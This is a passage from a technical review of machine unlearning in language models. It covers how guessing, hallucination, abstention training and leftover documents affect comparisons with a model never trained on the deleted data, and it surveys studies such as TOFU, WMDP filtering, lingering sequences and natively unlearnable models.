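The retain model has never seen the correct answers, so none of its responses can meet the last condition, and its true leakage rate under this rule is 0%. The judge had to determine whether an answer came from memory using only the text, without being told which model wrote it, and it was wrong in all 95 cases.

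The rest of the prompt makes this mistake more likely. It tells the judge to answer yes in borderline cases if any fact in the response matches the correct answer. Its final question is whether the response reveals any part of the private information, and it doesn't mention guessing there. A judge that relied on these lines would count every lucky guess. The Baku answer should have passed even on a looser reading of the rule, because its only specific fact is already in the question. Four examples are too few to estimate how many of the other 91 are like it.

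The figure is still useful as a baseline because the same judge assessed all the models with the same prompt, and it presumably mistakes guesses for memories in the others too. The forget set therefore accounts for about 74.5 points of the original model's 98.25% on direct questions. An unlearned model that matched the never-trained one would score about 23.75%, and every method in the table except the bare instruction scores well below that.

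### One correct guess among many attempts

Some evaluations collect many answers to the same question from a model and keep the most revealing one. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this because users normally receive sampled answers, which can contain information missing from the greedy answer. Its measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers.

In one example from MUSE's news articles, a Polish bus route to the town of Hel was numbered 666. The question asks for the new number, which is 669. The retrained model's greedy answer is a meaningless list of codes, but the most revealing of its 64 sampled answers gives 669. Another article in the retain set may have mentioned the change, but a guess would be enough because the question includes the old number and a new one is likely to be similar.

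If a model guesses correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one correct guess in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is 47%, and if p is 5%, it is 96%. With enough attempts, a model can therefore produce the right answer by guessing. The three unlearned models in the example also produce 669 at least once, but the retrained model does too, so this is little evidence that they have kept anything from the article. A person would also have to know the right answer already to pick it out from the 64. Leak@k scores are therefore most informative when compared with a retrained model's score for the same k.

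### Guessing from the answer options

Multiple-choice questions give a model more clues for guessing the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on an unfiltered corpus and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models are roughly never-trained models for an entire subject. The team tested them on WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 four-option questions, so random guessing would score 25%.

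Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team also gave three other language models the options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were correct on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. Three models guessing independently at random would all be correct on about 20. The highest-scoring model's reported knowledge cutoff is before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

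The team then scored its own models separately on these 405 questions and on the remaining 868:

| Model | All questions | Answerable from the options | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Both filtered models score about 15 points above chance in the first column but only 9 or 10 points above it on the remaining questions, so the first column alone can overstate how much knowledge the filters let through. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test without visible options, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each answer on its own. The filtered models scored at chance level on that version.

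Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, so the gap between them barely changed.

Test-taking tricks don't fully explain the results on the 405 questions, however. The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on them, compared with about 9 points on the rest. Knowing the subject apparently helps a model recognize a plausible option even without the question. Removing these questions makes the test harder to game, but it also removes the ones on which filtering made the most difference.

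Another approach is to write questions whose answers are hard to guess. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for SUITE, a benchmark for unlearning real events such as the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The benchmark's rules forbid questions with only a few possible answers. For example, they exclude asking which of the shuttle's two boosters failed, because a model would have a 50% chance of guessing right, but allow asking how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.

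SUITE needs such rules because it tests ordinary pretrained models and has no never-trained model for comparison. If the answers were impossible to guess, the never-trained model would score close to zero, and zero would be a reasonable target. The rules work less well for SUITE's reverse questions, which describe a fact and ask which event or object it belongs to. One asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Very few shuttles ever flew, and the answer to the reverse questions about this disaster is always Challenger. SUITE also counts a fact as remembered if any one of its many rephrased questions elicits it, which gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

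### Is a correct guess a disclosure?

One view is that a correct guess is harmless. If Elvin Mammadov's profile had named Ganja, another Azerbaijani city, as his home, the original model would have learned to answer "Ganja". The retain model would still answer "Baku", because its answer never depended on the profile. Anyone who knows Azerbaijani names could make the same guess, and would be wrong about everyone who comes from somewhere else, just as BERT was wrong about Daniel Ceccaldi. The formal definition of unlearning is consistent with this view, since it limits only what the forget set adds.

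The opposing view is that a correct guess can still expose the person who asked for the deletion. A reader who is told that Mammadov comes from Baku learns something true about him and can't tell from the answer whether the model remembered it or guessed. This matters more for sensitive facts. If Hsiao Yun-Hwa were a real person who had asked for her profile to be removed, it would be little comfort to her that the model had only inferred that she belongs to the LGBTQ+ community.

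Kim and colleagues take the second view, at least as a practical matter. They consider the usual definition insufficient, because a model that never saw the data can still infer some of it from common patterns. Their goal is to minimize leakage, and they accept that the result may behave differently from the retain model. For every question x and every fact k on the list, the unlearned model should satisfy

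Pr[the answer reveals k | x] ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Although it uses the same letter as the formal definition of unlearning, this ε is an absolute limit on how often the fact appears, however easy it is to guess. In the example of the novelist Ilona Kerek, the never-trained model answers "Hungarian" 60% of the time. With a tolerance of 5%, the unlearned model would have to give the most natural answer less often than a stranger who had only heard her name.

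Such avoidance can reveal the answer. If a model names Baku as the home of most Azerbaijani novelists but never of Mammadov, an observer may conclude that someone has blocked the answer and that Baku is correct. Avoidance also makes the model's answers unlike those of a never-trained model. Kim and colleagues measured the probability that the retain model assigns to the opening words of each model's answers to direct questions. The average probability per token was 0.86 for the retain model's own answers and 0.14 for CURE's, barely above the original model's 0.12.

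The two views also require treating the deleted data differently. A model retrained without the profile needs no record of what the profile contained, whereas CURE has to store those facts because it checks every draft against them.

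## Inventing an answer or admitting ignorance

The name Hsiao Yun-Hwa gives a clue to where she was born, but not to what her parents did for a living. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer about her parents' jobs from a TOFU retain model, which never saw her profile. The model answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a "diligent and dedicated research scientist". In the profile, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

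A model can also guess correctly and then invent a detail. The retain model that Kim and colleagues tested correctly guessed that Aysha Al-Hashim had written some historical fiction, but added that she drew on knowledge "from her parents' professions". The correct answer doesn't mention her parents. TOFU's profiles include the parents' professions, so the model had probably learned to write this kind of sentence from text about the other authors.

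Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their retain model's answers to the forget set. An answer counted as a hallucination if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the correct answer, which excludes admissions of ignorance. GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers as hallucinations. The other 26% include correct answers, vague answers and any abstentions. Kim and colleagues' judge found leaks in 23.75% of the answers from a different retain model, so if the two models behave alike, abstentions must be rare.

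### Why pretraining leads to invented answers

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and in most text a question about someone's birthday is followed by a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They also prove that a well-trained base model (a model after pretraining only) has to make such errors, even if its training text contains none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and the training text contains either that answer or "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of them that answer a question found nowhere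 else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text. For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, the two middle terms come to about 0.02, so a model with a δ near zero errs at least 18% of the time.

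An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the singleton rate, the share of items that appear only once in a sample, to approximate the probability that the next item will be new. A high singleton rate therefore implies many questions that the training text never covered, and the model can only guess at those. If Ilona Kerek's page were the only one that gave her birthday, the date would be a singleton in the original corpus. Removing the page would make her birthday one of the uncovered questions.

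A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because such replies are rare in ordinary text. In this account, a base model's abstention rate on questions its training data doesn't cover depends on how often people admit ignorance in similar text, not on whether the model has learned the fact.

A model can have low miscalibration overall and still be too confident about particular people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, with six facts per person. Without information about individuals, a model can do no better than give each birthplace or employer a probability equal to its frequency in the population. The models reached that level early and stayed there for a while. As soon as they began to learn about individuals, they also became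 overconfident about people who were not in the training data.

A real never-trained model may therefore spread its probability across possible answers less evenly than in the Bayes' rule calculation for Elvin Mammadov. It could put almost all of its probability on one wrong profession for his father, while a model trained from another seed puts almost all of it on a different one.

A model's size also affects what it does when it lacks the facts. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave the Pythia base models the opening of a list, such as 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", an artist who does not exist. No model abstained. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves, and about 15% of their answers were inventions, compared with over 30% for the larger models. An opening like this gives a model little opportunity to express doubt, but models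 still invented answers even when the team showed them how to abstain. Training on instructions and dialogue generally led to more invention and less repetition, although Llama 3 70B more often ended its list early or changed the subject.

### How fine-tuning sets the default answer

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains how fine-tuning affects a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Some fine-tuning questions concern things the base model learned in pretraining, and training on them mainly teaches it to state what it already knows. The model has no useful associations for unfamiliar questions, so it struggles to learn each answer separately. It can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this kind of answer a "blind guess" and propose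 that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with four-option questions. In one fine-tuning set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached that same B and C split.

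A second experiment used trivia questions and three versions of the fine-tuning data:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Typical response to unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Every question has its correct answer | Wrong answers |
| Unfamiliar questions have "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture that does not depend on familiarity |

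The second and third models were trained on the same number of admissions of ignorance, but only the second learned when to use them. Kang and colleagues identified the unfamiliar questions by having the base model answer each question 12 times and counting the wrong answers. To be useful, training examples that admit ignorance therefore have to fit what a particular model has learned.

The authors in TOFU's questions are all invented, so every question in its retain set is unfamiliar to the base model but is paired with a confident, specific answer. A retain model's training data, 3,600 such pairs, includes no examples of abstention. Its guess about an unknown author's parents is therefore a sentence in TOFU's style that names two professions, and the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa fits this pattern.

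### A signal for unfamiliar names

A model that invents an answer may still carry information about whether it encountered the name in training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

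Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The "unknown" component responded to Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and the "known" component responded to LeBron James. Both components worked in all four categories.

The team then changed the signals. When they strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also decline questions about a famous player. Removing the component's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

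The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any training on refusals, yet the components they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. Google's training data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals. A never-trained model may therefore have a signal that marks Kerek's name as unfamiliar and still invent a birthday for her, if nothing in its later training connected that signal to abstention. Fine-tuning on TOFU probably weakens any such connection, because it rewards confident answers about names absent from the base model's training data.

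### Rewards for guessing

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers earn rewards. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns on average

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

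which is better than −3 and worse than 0. As questions became unfamiliar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed and models trained under the second increasingly abstained. Under the second scheme, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

Most tests of language models give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests encourage guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds t.

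For example, suppose the never-trained model has an 82% chance of guessing Elvin Mammadov's home city and a 2% chance of guessing his father's profession. Under ordinary grading it should answer both questions, since even a 2% chance of being right is better than none. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score is 0.64 for the city and −0.96 for the profession, and the model should answer only the question about the city. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score for the city falls to −0.80 and the model should abstain on both, although its information about Mammadov hasn't changed.

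### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how they handle missing knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and does not penalize declining to answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

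The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining when it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

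On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% of all questions correct, so more knowledge does not explain a lower rate. The models differ in much more than their post-training, and each rate covers a different set of missed questions, so the cause isn't clear from these figures alone. Kang and colleagues came closer to isolating it. By changing only the labels or the rewards, they turned the same base model into one that guesses or one that abstains.

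### Which post-training belongs to the reference

For a chat assistant, the training procedure A includes the examples and rewards that teach it when to abstain. The never-trained model is therefore incomplete as a reference until someone specifies its post-training.

Abstention data complicate this, because they can depend on the forget set. Suppose that a developer quizzes the original base model, labels the questions it fails with "I don't know", and labels the rest with their correct answers. One question asks for Kerek's birthday. The base model has trained on her page and answers correctly, so the label is the date. Later the developer repeats pretraining without the page and has to decide what to do about the post-training data:

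- Reusing the data unchanged puts the birthday back into the model through the label.
- Deleting the question about Kerek avoids this, but all the other labels still fit the original model.
- Repeating the quiz with the retrained base model, which will almost certainly fail the question, changes the label to "I don't know".

If the quiz is part of A, only the third option gives the never-trained model. For a single page, the second would probably come close, since the model learns when to abstain from answering through thousands of other examples and can apply this to Kerek. The difference grows with the size of the forget set. If the developer removes every document on a subject but deletes only a few quiz questions, many of the remaining labels will be confident answers to questions unfamiliar to the retrained model. According to Kang and colleagues, a model trained on such labels learns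 to invent answers.

TOFU avoids the problem because it has no abstention data, but that limits what we can learn from its retain model. The makeup artist answer resulted from missing information combined with fine-tuning only on answered questions. If an assistant that rarely guesses had never been trained on that information, it would probably have declined to answer.

### Untargeted and targeted unlearning

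Yuan and colleagues divide unlearning methods by whether they specify what the model should answer afterwards. Untargeted methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, only remove the old answers, in the hope that the model will end up behaving like the retain model. Targeted methods train the model to give a chosen response to questions about the forget set, usually a refusal. For example, IDK fine-tuning pairs each of these questions with a refusal drawn at random from a list of 100.

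The team doubts that the retain model is a suitable goal for untargeted unlearning, because its behavior is unpredictable. Retraining a large model costs too much, finding every relevant document in a huge corpus is difficult, and a model that writes free text can respond in many more ways than a classifier with fixed labels. They also worry about invented answers. A person who has asked for deletion may wonder whether a false statement about them comes from the unlearning or from an ordinary weakness of the model. Others may believe and repeat the statement, and the person might then have to reveal the true facts to correct it.

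Yuan and colleagues' alternative for untargeted unlearning is to imitate a model with random parameters, which gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. The training loss for each token is

KL(P ‖ U) = log K − H(P)

where P is the model's prediction, U is the uniform distribution over the K tokens of the vocabulary, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. Minimizing the loss maximizes the entropy. This goal is easy to specify, and the team's method kept the model useful on other questions. But a model with random parameters has not learned from any text at all, so it is a poor stand-in for one that has missed a few documents. When the team repeated the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the unlearned model produced word fragments and stray symbols. Forget quality was 0.29 after the second pass of unlearning, a clear success by TOFU's standard,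 and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ after the third, although the output was gibberish both times.

A never-trained model can serve as a reference even though its individual answers are unpredictable, because an unlearned model can match how often it gives each one. For example, if the never-trained model says that an unknown author's father was a teacher in 10% of its answers and a makeup artist in 1%, an unlearned model can give those answers at the same rates. The formal definition requires this kind of match, and Cho and colleagues' FADE measure tests for it.

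The reply doesn't solve the practical problem. On TOFU, researchers can train a retain model and sample from it, but developers of large models rarely have a retrained model. Even one retrained model might not be enough. If never-trained models are as overconfident as Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest, one might answer "makeup artist" nearly every time and another "teacher", so researchers would need several models to estimate how often each answer occurs.

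Matching the never-trained model's distribution also doesn't address the harm of false answers, since an exact match would reproduce its inventions. But this objection applies to everyone missing from the training data, whether or not they asked for deletion. Post-training that teaches the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people would help all of them. It would also change the reference model's answers, so an unlearned model that matched them would seldom invent parents for Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

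### When "I don't know" departs from the reference

Refusing every question about the forget set is safe and easy to understand, but it matches the reference only where the never-trained model would also refuse, and TOFU's retain model almost never does. On direct questions, Kim and colleagues' retain model assigned an average probability of 0.86 per token to the opening words of its own answers. It assigned 0.013 to those of a model trained with DPO to prefer refusals over the original answers. At these rates, a 15-token opening has a probability of about 0.1 if it comes from the retain model and 5 × 10⁻²⁹ if it comes from the DPO model. The DPO model had also lost much of its general knowledge, so refusals may not account for the whole gap.

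*MEOW* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) similarly attributes DPO's low forget quality to replies like "I don't know", which do not fit the retain model's distribution of outputs. With Llama 2, DPO had a forget quality of 0.27 on TOFU's 1% forget set but 0.00 on the 5% and 10% sets. The paper calls unlearning "hard" if it leads to refusals or nonsense and "soft" if it leads to understandable wrong answers. Its own method trains the model on such wrong answers.

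That explanation is doubtful, because forget quality does not depend on what the model writes, and a model can learn to refuse while the correct answer stays probable. On the 10% set, Yuan and colleagues' best refusal method reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers to a ROUGE score of 0.04. But when they supplied the correct answer token by token, the model still gave each token an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.13 after NPO, which lowers these probabilities directly. Refusal training had mostly hidden the knowledge, which is a more likely reason for the poor forget quality.

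Refusals also tend to spread from questions about authors in the forget set to questions about authors in the retain set, because the two groups are similar. After plain IDK fine-tuning on the 5% set, the ROUGE score on the retain set was 0.01, so the model refused nearly everything. A never-trained model would still have answered those questions. When Yuan and colleagues added a second loss that makes refusals less probable and the original answers more probable on the retain set, the score rose to 0.76.

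If the reference's post-training includes well-fitted abstention data, "I don't know" is the right reply to many questions, but not all. Such a reference would nearly always abstain when asked for Kerek's birthday, but it might still answer "Hungarian" when asked which language she wrote in, because her name makes that a good guess. An unlearned model that declined both questions would match the reference only on the birthday.

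## Answers learned from the documents that remain

Ilona Kerek appears on a single web page, so a model retrained without that page can only guess about her or abstain. Well-known people, books and events appear in many documents. If the forget set covers only some of those documents, the never-trained model can learn the same sentence or fact from the rest and answer correctly without guessing.

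### Text that comes back word for word

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this for exact text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They pretrained models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether its greedy continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences exactly.

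The team deleted these sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. To find the copies, they slid a 50-token window over the whole corpus and deleted every window that matched. In the weakest version of the filter, a window had to match all 50 tokens of a sequence. In the stricter versions, a shared run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens was enough. The last three columns give the share of deleted sequences that the retrained models still completed word for word:

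| A window is deleted if it shares | Tokens kept | 304M model | 1.6B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20 tokens in a row | 99.38% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 tokens in a row | 98.38% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 tokens in a row | 69.05% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues call these texts lingering sequences. After exact deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 61,000 of them. The original and retrained models continue these texts identically, so an unlearning method that prevented the completions would move the model away from its reference. The smallest model has the highest rate of lingering sequences, perhaps because a small model can complete only heavily repeated or very predictable text.

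Near-copies explain many of the completions. One deleted sequence begins "The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution reads" and then quotes the amendment. The exact filter deletes this passage only where all 50 tokens match, so a page that introduces the amendment in other words or leaves out a comma stays in the corpus. The team ran a computationally intensive search for near-copies of six randomly chosen lingering sequences and found some for all six.

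Website templates have the same effect. One deleted sequence came from a genealogy site's page about the surname Mienert-barth. The retrained model completed it, including the site's typing errors ("adding to to our knowldge"), presumably because its training data still included the same paragraph on pages about other surnames.

The stricter filters catch most near-copies, and the sequences that a retrained model can still complete are increasingly ones that follow a pattern, such as a multiplication table or the alphabet. After the 5-token filter, the retrained model could also still complete a list of US presidents. Given the terms of George Washington and John Adams, it continued with Jefferson and Madison and the correct years. The filter had deleted every window that shared five consecutive tokens with the list, so the model probably learned the years from pages that phrase them differently.

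The strictest filter also deletes a lot of unrelated text, because many five-token phrases are ordinary English. Tightening the filter from 10 tokens to 5 lowers the 1.6-billion-parameter model's rate from 2.6% to 1.1% but removes another 29% of the corpus. In total, about 10 billion tokens are missing from the retrained model's training data, far more than the chosen sequences and their copies contain.

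Every lingering sequence that Liu and colleagues found had near-copies or followed an obvious pattern. Their rates probably understate how much the remaining documents contribute. They chose sequences that one model could complete, and a second model trained on the full corpus with another seed would have missed some of these. Part of the drop from 100% to 40% may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

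### Removing the documents that mention a fact

A fact can be worded in many ways, so it is harder to decide which documents to delete. One shortcut is to choose those that mention both the subject and the object of the fact, such as France and Paris for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing such documents stops a model from learning the fact.

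They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data and public checkpoints (copies saved during training). At several points early in pretraining, they picked facts the model had just learned. A fact qualified if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at the current one, and still right at each one up to a fixed later checkpoint. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents matching those facts in the next stretch of training data with unrelated ones, and repeated that part of the training.

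Documents that mention both the subject and the object of a chosen fact made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data. Replacing them lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact. The model did not learn the facts at all when the team replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, but this meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the other facts hardly changed in either case.

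The team edited only the data just before the model learned each fact, so documents from earlier in training could already have taught it most of what it needed. The experiment therefore tests the effect of recent exposure, which is a weaker test than retraining from the start without the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the remaining accuracy could also come from chains of documents that link the subject to the object through something else, or from documents that pair other terms the model represents similarly.

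The matching also picks up many documents that don't help answer the question. Paris and France can appear in the same document without any mention of a capital. The team used GPT-5 to check whether samples of matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. It labeled 9.8% to 61.3% of them as sufficient, depending on the dataset and the matching method. These labels agreed only moderately with a human annotator's, but a forget set built by matching terms can clearly be both too broad and too narrow.

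Many questions can't be reduced to a subject and an object. For these, the team used BM25, a standard search method, to rank documents by the keywords they share with the question, and replaced the highest-scoring ones. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, compared with a baseline of 25.0%. On MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, accuracy fell less, from 89.8% to 76.0%, with a baseline of 26.9%.

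The figure of 89.8% comes from a control run on unedited data. Nadkarni and colleagues selected only questions that the original checkpoint answered correctly, then repeated the training from the same starting point with the same documents in the same order. The repeated runs still missed about a tenth of the questions, which the team attributes to noise from spreading the computation over several processors. Fixing the random seed is therefore not enough to make a never-trained model's answers fully reproducible, at least for facts that a model has only just learned.

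### The same fact in another language

A search for documents about a person may also miss those in other languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can learn from such documents. They took a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English text and code and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in so that it would not forget what it had learned. They removed 500 facts from the Persian data but left the English data unchanged.

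They tested each fact in Persian with one correct and four wrong options, so random guessing would score 20%. In the hard version, the wrong options are similar to the right one, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. In the random version, the wrong options come from other facts of the same type.

| Persian training data | Persian tokens removed | Accuracy, hard options | Accuracy, random options |
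|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences that name the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

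The English model's score of 26.0% is a better floor than 20%, since a model can reach it without training on Persian. Training on the full Persian corpus adds 20.6 points on the hard options. Removing the sentences that name both subject and object leaves 14.0 of those points. Oji and colleagues think the model learned these remaining answers from the surrounding text, since an article can name its subject in one sentence and state the fact in another.

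Removing every sentence that names the subject leaves 6.4 points. The loss of text does not explain the drop, because accuracy did not fall in a control where the team randomly removed a similar amount of Persian but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object from the 500 facts.

Some of the remaining 6.4 points may reflect better guessing by a model that can now read Persian, rather than knowledge learned from English. To check, the team divided the facts by whether the same model got them right in English. With all the subjects removed from the Persian data, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and on 24.4% of the others. If this gap arose only because some facts are easier in any language, the English model should show a similar one. Its scores were 27.5% and 24.1%, so at least some knowledge crossed from English to Persian.

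This happened mainly for subjects that were common in the English data. For subjects mentioned there fewer than 1,000 times, the model's Persian accuracy on facts it answered correctly in English stayed near its lowest level. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, accuracy was 46% to 51%. Half of the Persian-related subjects, such as Persian historical figures, had fewer than about 300 English mentions, and facts about them hardly transferred.

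The neutral replacement sentences kept the subject's name in the Persian data without stating the fact. Unexpectedly, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with these sentences than when the name was missing altogether. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have formed a shallow association with the Persian name that weakened what it had learned from English. Repetitive sentences can also make a model worse in general, so the cause is uncertain.

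Deleting the documents in one language may be nearly enough to keep the never-trained model from answering questions about an obscure person, but it could still answer questions about a celebrity from documents in another language. The experiment covers only one pair of languages, which use different scripts, and a model that is very small by current standards. Transfer could be much stronger between languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish.

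### One article among six million

Wikipedia articles overlap heavily, so they are a good test of what a single document contributes. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles, treating each as a separate source they could later switch off. They call this type of model a NULL.

The design changes the feed-forward part of each layer, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. In the Wikipedia model, 500 of the hidden neurons in each layer form a shared backbone, active for every article. Another 8,000 are sinks, and each article uses only 100 of them. The article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator that selects the 100, so an article always uses the same ones. Two articles share on average only 1.25 sinks per layer (100 × 100 / 8,000), even if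 they cover similar topics.

Training separates specific facts from general ones without labels. If a fact appears in only one article, both the backbone and the article's sinks start to learn it. Training on other articles changes the backbone, which interferes with what it has learned, whereas each sink is active for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, leaving little error for the backbone to correct. When a fact appears in many articles, training reinforces it in the backbone. To unlearn an article, the team stops using that article's sinks and activates those of the most similar other article.

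Ghosal and colleagues tested the model on fill-in-the-blank questions and compared it with a model retrained without the target articles. They used a truth ratio, but inverted compared with TOFU's, so that the probability of the right answer is divided by the average probability of the wrong ones. A high value is therefore a sign of knowledge, and the team counts a fact as known if the ratio is above 1. They sorted the facts into three groups:

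- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear in one article, and the retrained model does not know them.
- Inferred facts also appear in one article, but the retrained model still gets them right.

Switching off an article's sinks sharply lowered the average truth ratio for its unique facts and left it nearly unchanged for inferred and shared facts. In all three groups, the ratio ended close to the retrained model's. Two standard unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, lowered the truth ratio for shared facts about as fast as for unique facts, so they removed knowledge that a model never trained on the article would have learned from other articles.

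The team used the retrained model to define unique and inferred facts, so that model's own scores on the two groups are expected. The main finding is that switching off the sinks has much the same effect as retraining, at least on average.

The threshold for counting a fact as "inferred" is also low. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 per token to the right answer and 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 to four wrong ones. The wrong answers average 0.20, so the ratio is 1.5 and the fact counts as known, although the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. A model with no information about a fact would have a ratio near 1, which could fall on either side of the threshold by chance. Inferred facts probably include lucky guesses and facts that another article states in different words, as well as some that the model worked out from related articles.

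A second experiment removed a whole book series. The team trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens, which included the seven Harry Potter books but came mostly from the C4 corpus of web pages. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic, gave each cluster its own sinks, and treated the books as one more cluster. With the books' sinks switched off, the model matched one trained only on C4 at predicting the books' text and answering 200 questions about them.

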